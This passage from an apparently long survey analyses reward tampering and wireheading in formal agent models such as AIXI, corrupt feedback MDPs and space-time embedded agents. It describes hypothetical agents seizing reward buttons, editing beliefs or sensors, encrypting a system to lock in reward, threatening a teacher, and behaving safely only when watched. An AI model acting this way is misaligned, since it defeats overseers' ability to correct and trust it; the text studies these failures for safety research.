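$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The designer wants the agent to use the path through the state $S_2$, for example by pushing the diamond into the goal area. The path through $\Theta_2$ represents stepping on a tile, which changes the reward for objects already in the goal area.

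*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines when an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable such as $\Theta_2$, meaning that controlling the variable is a means of getting reward. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. We give $\Theta_2$ the value it would have had if the agent had acted differently, and leave the agent's other effects as they were. The agent has the incentive if this changes the expected reward under every optimal policy.

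The paper proves that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a reward. A diagram admits an incentive if the incentive exists for at least one set of numerical relationships that fits the diagram. We can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

This is why a diagram can rule out an incentive. If no path from the agent's decision to its reward runs through a variable, either the decision cannot affect the variable or the variable cannot affect the reward. Changing the variable to the value it would have had under another decision then leaves the reward unchanged, whatever the numerical details of the model. The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts may change the user's opinions, and those opinions affect clicks, so a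 path runs through the opinions. The designer can remove it by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Agents that judge future outcomes by their current reward function rely on a similar removal of paths.

A path, by contrast, never proves that an incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another. If someone locked the tiles in the grid, we could still draw the arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta_2$, but the probabilities for $\Theta_2$ would not depend on the action. An agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state also has no reason to change it, even though the path exists. To show that the incentive exists in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, we need to compare rewards. With all three objects in the goal area, the reward is 3 if the agent has flipped the diamond tile and 1 if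 it has not.

Ruling out an incentive also depends on drawing the right diagram, because a missing arrow is an assumption about the world. Someone who modelled *Super Mario* without an arrow from the player's moves to the code that keeps the score could prove that the player has no incentive to alter that code, but the proof would not apply to the real game. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowledge of the causal structure and cannot compare the strength of different incentives. *Agent Incentives* also leaves open what an agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention separately, in terms of why an agent chose its policy, but shows that the same graphical test applies to both incentives and intentions.

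### What the models leave out

In a corrupt feedback MDP, a state is a label with no internal structure, so no part of it corresponds to a sensor, a wire or a person. Kumar and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a supervisor who reads inaccurate news. The news may badly corrupt feedback that the supervisor gives by approving or disapproving of actions, but it has no effect if the feedback is the supervisor's bank balance. One corruption function can represent both cases, but only if the modeller records the type of feedback in the state.

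*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the monitor that reports rewards its own state, separate from the environment's. If a human supervisor leaves the room, the monitor's state changes and the agent stops seeing rewards, but the task stays the same. However, the learning guarantees described in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) require a truthful monitor, which reports either the true reward or nothing, so they do not cover a jammed meter that shows 5.

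A lack of feedback can be enough to prevent learning. In one example from the exploration paper, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never observe the result of going left, so it cannot discover whether it should, much as the robot cannot discover whether to shower or bake.

The modeller also has to choose the corruption function by hand. A result about additive corruption is of little use for understanding a system in which tampering overwrites the feedback, and the modeller cannot work out from the mathematics which description fits a given machine. This was one reason for building REALab, a simulator in which the physics of movable objects determines how feedback becomes corrupt.

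The corrupt feedback MDP also assumes that the scorer's inputs are clean. The function $\delta$ receives the actual state and query, and corruption affects only its answer. A real supervisor may correctly score what a camera image shows when the image itself is misleading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* drops this assumption by computing the implemented reward from an observation and the intended reward from the hidden state, so an action that directly changes the observation can manipulate the reward. The boundary between the scorer and the rest of the world can also be unclear. Kumar and colleagues imagine an assistant that enlarges the text on its user's screen, which is ordinary help but also makes parts of a feedback survey harder to notice.

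All three main models also assume that a single true reward function exists and never changes. That is reasonable for counting cans but less so for a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a model much like the one with a modifiable reward function. Parameters $\theta$ represent a person's state of mind, and both $\theta$ and the state of the world change in response to the agent's actions. But the model has no $\Theta_*$, so no set of parameters counts as the correct one.

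In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them and rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one 100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans at least three steps ahead, will convert him. His original preferences imply that it should never show him this material, while his later ones imply that it always should. Carroll and colleagues argue that choosing between these standards is a value judgement, which the mathematics of the model may not settle. A different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. The modifiable reward function avoids this difficulty only because its designer has already chosen a standard by fixing $\Theta_*$.

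Their paper separates what an agent caused from what would have happened anyway. An agent influences the reward if $\theta$ develops differently under its policy than it would if the agent did nothing. By this test, dust that would have jammed the meter anyway does not count as the agent's influence. But the test alone cannot identify tampering, because visiting the user to have the tiles corrected in the rocks-and-diamonds grid also counts as influence.

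### Corruption functions and likelihoods

Another approach to unreliable feedback, Bayesian reward learning, treats the true reward as a hidden quantity and the feedback as evidence about it. To update its beliefs, the agent needs a likelihood, the probability of each possible piece of feedback given each possible true reward. Kumar and colleagues observe that likelihoods and corruption functions play similar roles, since both connect true feedback to observed feedback.

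Suppose the household robot thinks it equally likely that showering is worth 1 or 0. It steps into the shower and its sensor shows 1. If the robot uses a likelihood in which the sensor is right 95% of the time in every state, with independent errors, it is now 95% confident that showering is worth 1. A second reading of 1 raises this to about 99.7%. If it instead uses a likelihood in which a wet sensor always shows 1, the readings contain no information and its confidence stays at 50%.

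The robot never observes the true reward, so it cannot learn from its rewards which likelihood is right, and the designer has to supply it. For human feedback, designers often assume that people act approximately rationally, meaning they are more likely to choose actions that serve their goals. Everitt and colleagues note that such a likelihood does not describe feedback the agent has tampered with, which need not look like a rational person's choices. Many common likelihoods also ignore the state in which the person gives the feedback, and tampering works by changing that state.

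Designers of agents for corrupt feedback MDPs usually handle this uncertainty by looking for an algorithm that succeeds for a whole class of corruption functions, whereas a Bayesian designer typically commits to one likelihood. Designing for a class avoids having to know exactly how the feedback will fail, but the guarantee holds only for that class. The Bayesian approach covers more kinds of error, because it doesn't assume that feedback is accurate when it leaves the provider. According to Kumar and colleagues, the Bayesian approach also learns more effectively than direct reward maximisation under many corruption functions. However, an agent with the wrong likelihood may exploit the difference between the reward it has inferred and the true one.

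## What changes when sensors, beliefs and the agent itself are also parts of the world?

The models described so far put the reward mechanism in the world but keep the agent's sensors, memory and program outside it. Majha and colleagues bring in the sensors and the memory. They start with AIXI, whose actions affect only the state of the world. In a series of causal diagrams, they then add arrows from the agent's action to six other parts: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation signal, the observation function, the agent's belief, and the rule that updates the belief. As before, the agent has a reason to influence one of these parts only if its reward depends on that part.

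### The reward signal and the reward function

The first arrow runs from the action $a_t$ to the reward signal $r_t$, the number the agent receives. An agent that maximises its future rewards always has a reason to influence this signal directly. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, imagine an automated system administrator that earns reward for keeping a computer system fast and secure. While monitoring a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that tracks its own reward almost perfectly. It changes the variable to raise its reward far beyond the normal range, then starts encrypting the system with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

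The second arrow points to the reward function $R_t$, which the agent's actions can change, as in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent has a reason to install a function that gives every state the maximum reward. In another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update.

### Sensors

The observation function $O_t$ gives the probability of each observation in each state, and the observation signal $o_t$ is what the agent receives. For a robot with a camera, the function includes the lens and the image software, and the signal is the image.

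Majha and colleagues first assume that reward depends on the state, so $r_t = R_t(s_t)$. A false image then brings no reward, and they conclude that the agent has no reason to interfere with its sensors. But a real reward mechanism has to observe the state somehow, so they next make the reward depend on the observation, with $r_t = R_t(o_t)$. The sensors are the same as before, but the agent's actions can now affect its reward through the observation. The agent therefore has a reason to make itself see $o_{\max}$, the observation with the highest reward. It can bypass the sensor and feed itself this observation, or change the observation function so that every state produces it. For example, Everitt and Hutter describe a surveillance agent that is rewarded for low crime and short-circuits its cameras so that it sees no crime.

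The conclusion about state-based rewards is slightly too strong, because observations guide later actions, and those actions change the state. A robot rewarded for a clean floor has a reason to wipe its lens, since it will then find more dirt to remove, but it has no reason to deceive itself about whether the floor is clean.

Majha and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between state and observation is hard to draw. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of an agent that earns reward when its camera shows smiling faces, so it places a photo of many smiling faces in front of the camera. The photo is an object in the world, and the camera shows it accurately. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* calls an action task-focused if it influences observations only by changing the state. Placing the photo is task-focused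 by this definition, unless the modeller treats the space in front of the lens as part of the sensor.

The agent's reasons to tamper also depend on how it compares plans. The agents above choose the plan with the highest predicted reward signal. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that instead predicts its future observations and scores them with its current reward function. This score doesn't use future signals or future reward functions, so the agent gains nothing by altering them, but it can still gain by altering its observations.

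### Beliefs

One proposal for protecting the observations is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it sees. Its belief $b_t$ is a probability distribution over states, which an update rule $B_t$ calculates from past actions and observations, and the reward is $R_t(b_t)$.

Suppose a room contains ten pieces of dirt, and a cleaning robot with time for one action loses a point for each piece.

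| Robot's action | Dirt in the room | Dirt it sees | Dirt it believes is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Covers its camera | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Edits its belief | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the reward depends on the dirt in the room, the robot does best by cleaning, which earns −2. If it depends on the dirt the robot sees, covering the camera earns 0. Basing the reward on the robot's belief about the dirt removes the incentive to cover the camera, because a robot that does so still believes the dirt is there and earns −10. But the robot can now earn 0 by editing its belief.

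Majha and colleagues add one arrow to the belief and another to the update rule. A robot that can inspect its own memory could overwrite its belief with $b_{\max}$, the belief with the highest reward. It could also replace its update routine with one that returns $b_{\max}$ whatever it observes. They ask whether exact Bayesian updating would prevent this, since Bayes' rule leaves no room for choosing a conclusion, but they do not settle the question. Their own example suggests it would not, because the robot updates its beliefs perfectly and then edits the memory address that holds the result.

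A commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* proposes that the robot instead use its present model to predict how much dirt each plan would leave behind, and judge the plan by that prediction. Editing its belief would then score −10, because the model predicts that the dirt will stay. Another commenter replies that this depends on what the robot currently values, since it could place a high value on futures in which it has tampered.

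### Four versions of a blue tile

Majha and colleagues tested part of this scheme in a simulator. Aslanides (2017) had built a demonstration, in *AIXIjs*, where an approximation of AIXI searches a grid for a dispenser, a tile that gives a reward with some fixed probability. The agent receives a small penalty for moving and a larger one for bumping into a wall. The grid also contains a blue tile. If the agent steps on it, every later reward becomes the largest whole number that the programming language JavaScript can safely handle, about $9 \times 10^{15}$.

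This tile changes the reward signal. Majha and colleagues added three other versions. The first replaces the reward function with one that gives every state the maximum reward. The second replaces the observation signal, so that the agent appears to be surrounded by dispensers wherever it goes. The third changes the observation function, so that every tile looks like a dispenser. The simulated agents used all four versions. The grids were 7 to 20 tiles wide, and the agent knew the position of everything except the dispenser.

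Whether an agent found the tile depended on its horizon, the fixed number of steps ahead that it simulates. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but they took it consistently when the horizon was long enough. An agent that plans six steps ahead cannot account for the benefit of a tile eight steps away. The plan needs to include only one reward after the tile, because that reward exceeds anything else in the grid.

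A longer horizon helps only if the planner can search it. With five possible actions per step, there are 15,625 sequences of six actions but about 244 million sequences of twelve. Aslanides used a horizon of six and 600 simulated futures per decision as the standard settings, and warned that the planner may miss a reward many steps ahead.

The experiments show that these agents tamper when they find the opportunity, but cover only part of the theory. No tile changed the agent's beliefs or update rule, and the paper did not test its prediction that an agent whose reward depends on the state will ignore a tile that falsifies only its observations. The four tiles are also much the same for a planner, because each leads to the maximum reward at every later step.

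### Which agents are vulnerable?

Majha and colleagues call an agent dualistic if its actions affect only the state, and partially embedded if they can affect other parts of the diagram too. For an environment $q$, they write $\Pi_D(q)$ for the set of policies of the dualistic agent and $\Pi_P(q)$ for that of the partially embedded agent. A partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

$$\Pi_D(q) \neq \Pi_P(q)$$

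in every "non-simple" environment, meaning one in which neither set contains all possible policies. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common, in which case it always tampers. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to distinguish the two kinds of agent reliably.

The definition is hard to apply because it doesn't specify whether the sets contain the policies an agent could follow or those it would choose. If they contain every available policy, an agent may count as vulnerable because it can reach its sensors, even if its reward doesn't depend on them. If they contain only the policies it would choose, the requirement that the sets differ in every non-simple environment is too strict. An agent with a horizon of six may tamper when the blue tile is two steps away but act like a dualistic agent when the tile is far out of reach, so it would not count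 as vulnerable.

The definition also ignores whether a change is harmful. A robot that wipes its lens improves its observation function, so wiping the lens counts as wireheading. Majha and colleagues admit that their definition may wrongly include some desirable changes. They find it hard to see why an agent pursuing a wrongly designed reward would correct it without human involvement, but easier to imagine an agent improving its observation function, because better data would help it achieve its existing goals. Allowing such corrections makes the agent less predictable, but forbidding them limits its ability to improve itself.

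Conditions like those in the rocks-and-diamonds model could forbid covering the lens but allow wiping it. The diagram alone cannot distinguish the two actions, because it represents both with the same arrow.

### An agent whose code is in the world

In Majha and colleagues' model, the agent still has a fixed channel for its actions, and nothing in the world rewrites its program. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removes these protections in two stages.

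They first describe space-embedded agents. The world contains the agent's code and memory, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power runs the code. At each step, the current policy $\pi_t$ outputs an action and a proposed next policy, $\pi'_{t+1}$. The environment then produces the actual next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, which may be the proposed policy, the proposed policy with an observation written into its memory, or an entirely different program. The agent doesn't need a separate observation channel, because the environment can write information directly into its memory. The agent can also predict that people will upgrade its code, which AIXI cannot do even in principle.

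An environment that contains the agent's code can also base rewards on that code. For any agent, we can construct an environment that detects its initial program and gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step, and every other agent a reward of 1. Orseau and Ring conclude that no reinforcement learning agent is as good as every other agent in all environments, even asymptotically, that is, after unlimited learning. Learning doesn't help because the reward depends on the agent's code, not its behaviour. Two programs that always choose the same actions could receive opposite rewards because one contains an extra comment. A Cartesian environment could not treat them differently, since it receives only their actions.

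This result covers worst cases, and such a hostile environment may be very unlikely. We can still compare agents by their average performance across environments, weighted by each environment's probability, which is how Orseau and Ring define the best agent.

### An agent that the world computes

In the second stage, the environment also runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring call the result a space-time-embedded agent. Its thinking speed depends on the world it lives in, so the model needs no separate time limit. The designers choose only the initial program $\pi_1$, which can be at most $\tilde{l}$ bits long. The best choice is

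$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1),$$

where

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[ \gamma_t \, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \right].$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, including its program and memory. The sum runs over all possible contents.
- $\pi_{<t}$ is the history of these contents before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the history up to and including step $t$.
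- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world produces $\pi_t$ after that history. It covers both what the program does and what the rest of the world does to it.
- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility of the history so far, a number between 0 and 1.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The weights of all steps add up to 1.
- $V(\pi_{1:t})$ is the expected value of everything that happens afterwards.

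The equation has no separate symbols for actions, observations or rewards. Actions and observations are changes the world makes to its own contents as it runs.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life. The world is a grid of live or dead cells, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a block of cells. Its utility is 1 while a particular pattern inside it, which they call its heart, survives, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may hit and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest.

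Suppose 100 steps count equally, each with a weight of 0.01, and there is a 50% chance that a glider arrives after 20 steps. An undefended heart has an expected value of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.6$. A program that deflects the glider four times in five loses its heart 10% of the time, so its expected value is $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.92$.

### What becomes of reward

In this model, a utility over histories replaces reward, and it is not sent to the agent as a signal. Orseau and Ring point out that the best program need not represent $u$ or $\gamma$. A program that deflects gliders may contain no description of its heart and no number that records whether the heart is intact. The designers used the utility to choose this program, but it may play no part in how the program works.

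The utility does not have to depend on the agent's original cells. The heart may drift across the grid, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur or disappear. Orseau and Ring also allow $\pi_t$ to cover the entire world after the first step, so the utility could depend, for example, on the total number of live cells.

Whether tampering raises the agent's utility depends on what the utility function $u$ measures. If $u$ equals the number stored in a certain group of cells, the best program may write the maximum there, much as the earlier agent jammed its meter. If $u$ measures the diamonds in the world, changing that number does not by itself raise utility. In either case, no event in the world can change the function $u$. The model places the agent entirely inside the world but leaves $u$, the standard for judging the agent, outside it, where earlier models put the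 true reward.

Soares also argues for scoring agents by what happens in the world, because scoring them by their observations favours agents that take over their input channels. This requires finding the things we care about in a description of the world, which Soares calls the ontology identification problem. It is easy for the heart, because both the heart and the world consist of cells, but harder for diamonds. A designer may define diamonds as carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, but the agent's world may run on quantum mechanics or undiscovered physics. The designer would then have to work out what counts as an atom in that world. Using a diamond detector's reading instead would avoid this difficulty, but the agent could tamper with the detector.

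### Does the model assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter accept that Orseau and Ring's final model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they object that it makes too few assumptions to convince them that it is a useful theory of intelligence. A small example from the Game of Life supports their objection. A two-by-two square of live cells never changes if nothing touches it. If the heart is such a square and no glider ever comes near it under $\rho$, a program consisting of just the square has the highest possible value, so the theory ranks it as highly as any agent that can learn and plan.

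With a different $\rho$ or $u$, the best program might need great intelligence, but the theory's user must supply both. Soares objects that $\rho$ must already describe our beliefs about the environment, so the equation explains little about how an agent inside a world could learn what that world is like. Orseau and Ring write that they "greatly lack insight into ρ". They present the equation as a precise statement of the goal of people trying to build general AI. Neither objection refutes that claim, but both show that the equation gives little help in reaching the goal.

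Adding assumptions makes it possible to prove more. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, consider worlds that can run any algorithm and in which every cell follows the same local rule, such as the Game of Life. Their agent is an automaton inside such a world, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal state. It can, but need not, receive an external reward through its input cells. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a different objective, interactivity, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past behaviour makes that future easier to predict.

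Lewandowski and colleagues prove that a boundary between agent and environment can reappear in such a world. This happens when, over some fixed number of steps, the input cells are exactly the outside cells that determine what happens to the internal state. The automaton then behaves like an ordinary agent that sees part of its environment and acts on it. But this boundary does not protect the agent. If its input consists of all the cells surrounding it, a glider that destroys its internal state counts as an observation.

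## Would an agent that takes itself to be outside the world still tamper?

An agent can be part of the world and still plan as if it were outside, as AIXI would. AIXI can still learn how its reward mechanism works and how to take it over, because it treats reward as something the world produces.

### The AIXI formula

AIXI's life consists of $m$ cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action in one line. It is easier to follow in two. Let $x_i$ stand for the percept $(o_i, r_i)$, let $a_{1:m}$ and $x_{1:m}$ stand for all the actions and percepts of AIXI's life, and let $W$ be the weight of that whole history:

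$$W = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_{1:m}) = x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} W \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i$$

The symbols work as follows:

- $q$ is a program that could be generating everything AIXI perceives. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given $q$ and a list of actions, $U$ prints the observations and rewards that follow.
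- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simpler environments count for more. $W$ adds up the weights of all programs that print a given history. Programs that contradict what AIXI has already perceived drop out, which is how it learns.
- $\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i$ is the total reward from the present cycle to the last.
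- The alternating sums and maximisations look ahead through the rest of AIXI's life. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximisation picks the best action in reply, much as a chess program considers moves and countermoves.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action that begins the best plan.

Environments that involve chance need no separate treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can represent them. AIXI is uncomputable, so no real machine can follow the rule exactly.

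Reward appears twice in the formula, in the total that AIXI maximises and in the output of the program $q$. The formula has no symbol for a button, a sensor or a person who scores the agent. If these things exist, they are part of whatever world $q$ simulates.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI slightly differently, as uncertain about both the environment's dynamics and the reward function, and as treating simpler candidates for each as more likely. Separating the two does not protect the reward from tampering, because AIXI still has to learn the reward function from the rewards it receives, and one candidate is "reward is 1 whenever the button is down".

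By definition, AIXI also achieves the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that averages the reward an agent collects over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Because the score counts observed reward, an agent that can reach a reward button raises its score by pressing it, whatever the button's owner intended.

### Learning to press the reward button

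Demski and Garrabrant imagine that AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. They argue that AIXI will use its intelligence to take control of the button, because that brings more reward than working out what the programmers want.

AIXI could reach this conclusion in the following example. Suppose a person presses the button after every second cycle of work, and each press gives a reward of 1. AIXI has never touched the button, so two programs fit its experience equally well. The work program gives a reward for every two cycles of work. The button program gives a reward whenever the button is pressed, whoever presses it. If the button program is three bits longer, it has one eighth of the work program's weight, and so a probability of 1/9.

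With 100 cycles left, steady work earns 50 under either program. AIXI could instead spend one cycle pressing the button. If the button program is correct, AIXI can continue pressing and earn 100. If the work program is correct, it gets nothing for that cycle and earns 49 from the remaining 99. The expected total is

$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 100 + \tfrac{8}{9} \times 49 \approx 54.7,$$

so AIXI tries the button. One press eliminates whichever program is wrong. With these numbers, the experiment is worthwhile as long as the button program is at most five bits longer than the work program.

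The real AIXI considers infinitely many programs, including some in which touching the button brings a penalty, so the outcome depends on their weights too. But AIXI needs no hypothesis about itself in this example, because the button, the wire and the person are all in the environment, between its actions and its percepts. The blue tile in *AIXIjs* was likewise part of the grid that the simulated agents were learning about.

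A Cartesian agent can learn about its own hardware. Bensinger describes a computable version of AIXI that sees only through an outward-facing camera. It could study its shadow, look in a mirror or read its specifications. It would then notice that the state of a certain circuit predicts its reward better than anything its programmers care about, and that it can change the circuit directly. Bensinger calls such an agent a preference solipsist because its preferences concern only its own inputs.

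Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain, rewarded partly for its own physical condition and partly by a teacher. Among other things, he says, it might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter had already discussed this possibility in his 2005 book on AIXI. Hibbard's own example is an agent that performs brain surgery on the person it serves, so that the person rewards it whether or not it helps. Hutter thought AIXI would probably not hack its reward system in the way people take drugs, because an early death would reduce its long-term reward, but he cited a paper on the question for comparison.

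Punishment might deter the agent. An anonymous AIXI specialist who replied to Bensinger argued that designers could give AIXI very low rewards whenever it tried to tamper. AIXI explores only as much as its expectations justify, so it might never test the button again, although the specialist thought this could be very hard to maintain over long periods. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI, illustrates a weakness in such training with a robot whose trainers punish it for approaching cliffs. The robot notices that a person's hand moves towards the punishment button before each punishment, and infers that it can approach the cliff safely when nobody is there. A robot punished for approaching its reward button could make the same inference.

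### What AIXI cannot represent

AIXI can consider any computable environment, but it always assumes that it perceives whatever the environment program prints. Bensinger calls this assumption a bridge rule, and AIXI cannot revise it. AIXI can therefore represent interference with anything that affects a percept before it arrives, such as the button, the camera, or the memory cell that holds the reward until AIXI reads it. It cannot represent later interference, such as a change to its record of past percepts or to the calculation that chooses its actions. The formula calculates future actions on the assumption that AIXI will still exist, with its memory intact, and will choose actions in the same way.

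AIXI also cannot consider a world that contains AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and it is not. A computable version called AIXItl considers only programs up to a maximum length $l$, but AIXItl is itself longer than $l$, so it cannot consider a world that contains itself either. It is also far too slow to be practical. If $l$ is 1,000 bits, each action takes more than $10^{300}$ steps of computation.

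Bensinger's example of the danger is an AIXI that drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. It predicts percepts for every cycle, including those after the impact, when it will no longer exist to receive them.

The anonymous specialist disputed this. For the purpose of choosing actions, death is equivalent to a blank observation and a fixed reward that continue forever, and AIXI's hypotheses include programs that print that output. Damage to the machine can also look like a change in the environment. If a fault makes the left arm move whenever AIXI tries to move the right one, AIXI can learn this as a fact about the arms. The formula partly supports the specialist. A program that stops printing before cycle $m$ matches no complete history, so it adds nothing to the sum, just as if its total reward were 0.

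Bensinger answers that such programs have too little weight. A program that reproduces all past percepts and then goes blank is longer than one that reproduces them and continues as before. AIXI has never experienced going blank, so nothing has eliminated the shorter program. He concedes that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, AIXI might well expect a 2 followed by endless zeros, but a robot's experiences just before it walks off a cliff are unlikely to form such a pattern. The two sides disagree about the lengths of programs, but neither calculates them.

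Hutter thought AIXI would leave its reward system alone because hacking it could be fatal, but this deters AIXI only if it predicts the danger. If Bensinger is right, AIXI might open its own case to reach the reward wire and give too little weight to the risk of cutting its power. The Cartesian assumption would then remove a reason for caution without removing AIXI's incentive to tamper.

### Is the Cartesian assumption to blame?

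V_V, the reader who objected to Bensinger's account of learning, also objected to his list of AIXI's faults. According to V_V, wireheading is a general problem for agents that maximise reward, whatever they believe about themselves. The anvil problem is a general one for agents that learn by trial and error in a world where some mistakes are permanent. V_V thought that only self-modification might depend on the Cartesian assumption, and that AIXI doesn't need to modify itself because it is already an ideal agent.

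V_V is right about wireheading. In the button example, AIXI presses the button because it maximises a number that the environment produces, and replacing its self-model would not change the sums. Bensinger accepts that some Cartesian agents do not wirehead and that some agents that do are not Cartesian. He mentions a variant of AIXI, proposed by Alex Mennen, whose preferences concern patterns inside the environment program instead of the rewards it prints. Its self-model is as Cartesian as AIXI's, but Bensinger expects wireheading to be a more tractable problem for it. An agent's goal and its self-model therefore have separate effects:

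| What the agent maximises | It takes itself to be outside the world | It takes itself to be part of the world |
|---|---|---|
| The reward it receives | Has reason to seize the button, but may overlook damage to itself | Has reason to seize the button and to protect the hardware it uses to do so |
| A pattern in the world | Gains nothing from the reward signal itself, but may overlook damage to itself | Gains nothing from the reward signal itself, and has reason to protect its hardware |

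The objection is less convincing about the anvil. V_V points out that people start with an innate fear of cliffs and snakes, and that an AI would need some equivalent. But people also learn from what happens to others. In Bensinger's example, someone who has never taken a particular hallucinogen can find out what it does to other brains and conclude that it would do something similar to theirs. AIXI could predict the behaviour of those brains at least as well, but its bridge rule gives it no way to count itself as one of them. The Cartesian assumption therefore prevents it from using what happens to others to learn that an action would be fatal without trying it.

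As for self-modification, V_V's point protects only the ideal AIXI. Any real approximation would run on limited hardware that it could improve or damage.

### Joint AIXI

AIXI's formula treats the agent's actions as inputs, so its hypotheses assign probabilities to percepts given the actions, but not to the actions themselves. Wyeth and Hutter study what they consider the most direct way to change this. Their joint AIXI predicts a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so its hypotheses must cover its own behaviour as well as the world's. They note that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail.

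Joint AIXI weights each hypothesis by how well it predicts the whole sequence, including the action under consideration, so the agent's own action becomes evidence about the world. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses about a lever that does nothing. In one, every reward is 1 and the agent pulls the lever 90% of the time. In the other, every reward is 0 and the agent pulls it 10% of the time. Ordinary AIXI would expect a reward of 0.5 whatever it did. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 if it pulls the lever and 0.1 if it does not, so it pulls. This is evidential decision theory, which means choosing actions for what they indicate as well as what they cause.

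Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a very simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and observes only a reward equal to its choice. Ordinary AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes. If a 10-bit program copies each action into the reward, that program alone guarantees that AIXI assigns the correct sequence of rewards a probability of at least $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, however long the sequence becomes. This probability is the product of the probabilities AIXI assigns to each successive reward, so it can stay above this bound only if those probabilities approach 1.

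Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem about sequence prediction to prove that, for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards falls towards 0. Although the reward has equalled the action every time, in infinitely many cycles the agent's confidence that it will do so again stays below some fixed value less than 1.

Normalising joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol, by dividing each by their total, fixes this. The total can be less than 1 because some of its hypotheses stop producing output. If the correct reward has a probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.01, the normalised probability of the correct reward is $0.60/0.61$, or about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that normalised predictions approach certainty in every computable, deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the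 agent takes.

Together, the two theorems show that the original agent goes wrong in the copying environment because it keeps expecting that there may be no further reward, not because it keeps expecting the wrong reward. Normalisation only removes the probability that the sequence will end, and this is enough to make the predictions converge.

The failure occurs only for uncomputable sequences of actions, chosen adversarially in the proof. It cannot occur under the best policy in the copying environment, which is to choose 1 every time, because that sequence is computable. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI, choosing its own actions, would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. The positive result covers only deterministic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, though the question remains open. It also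 gives no rate of learning, and it concerns the accuracy of predictions along the path the agent takes, not the quality of its choices.

They describe another remedy, which is to keep the same hypotheses but weight them only by how well they have predicted percepts. The resulting mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so it also learns the copying rule. In all of these versions, the reward is still one of the percept's two parts. Predicting its own actions gives the agent a partial model of itself, but its only goal is still the reward it receives.

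### Where later variants put the reward

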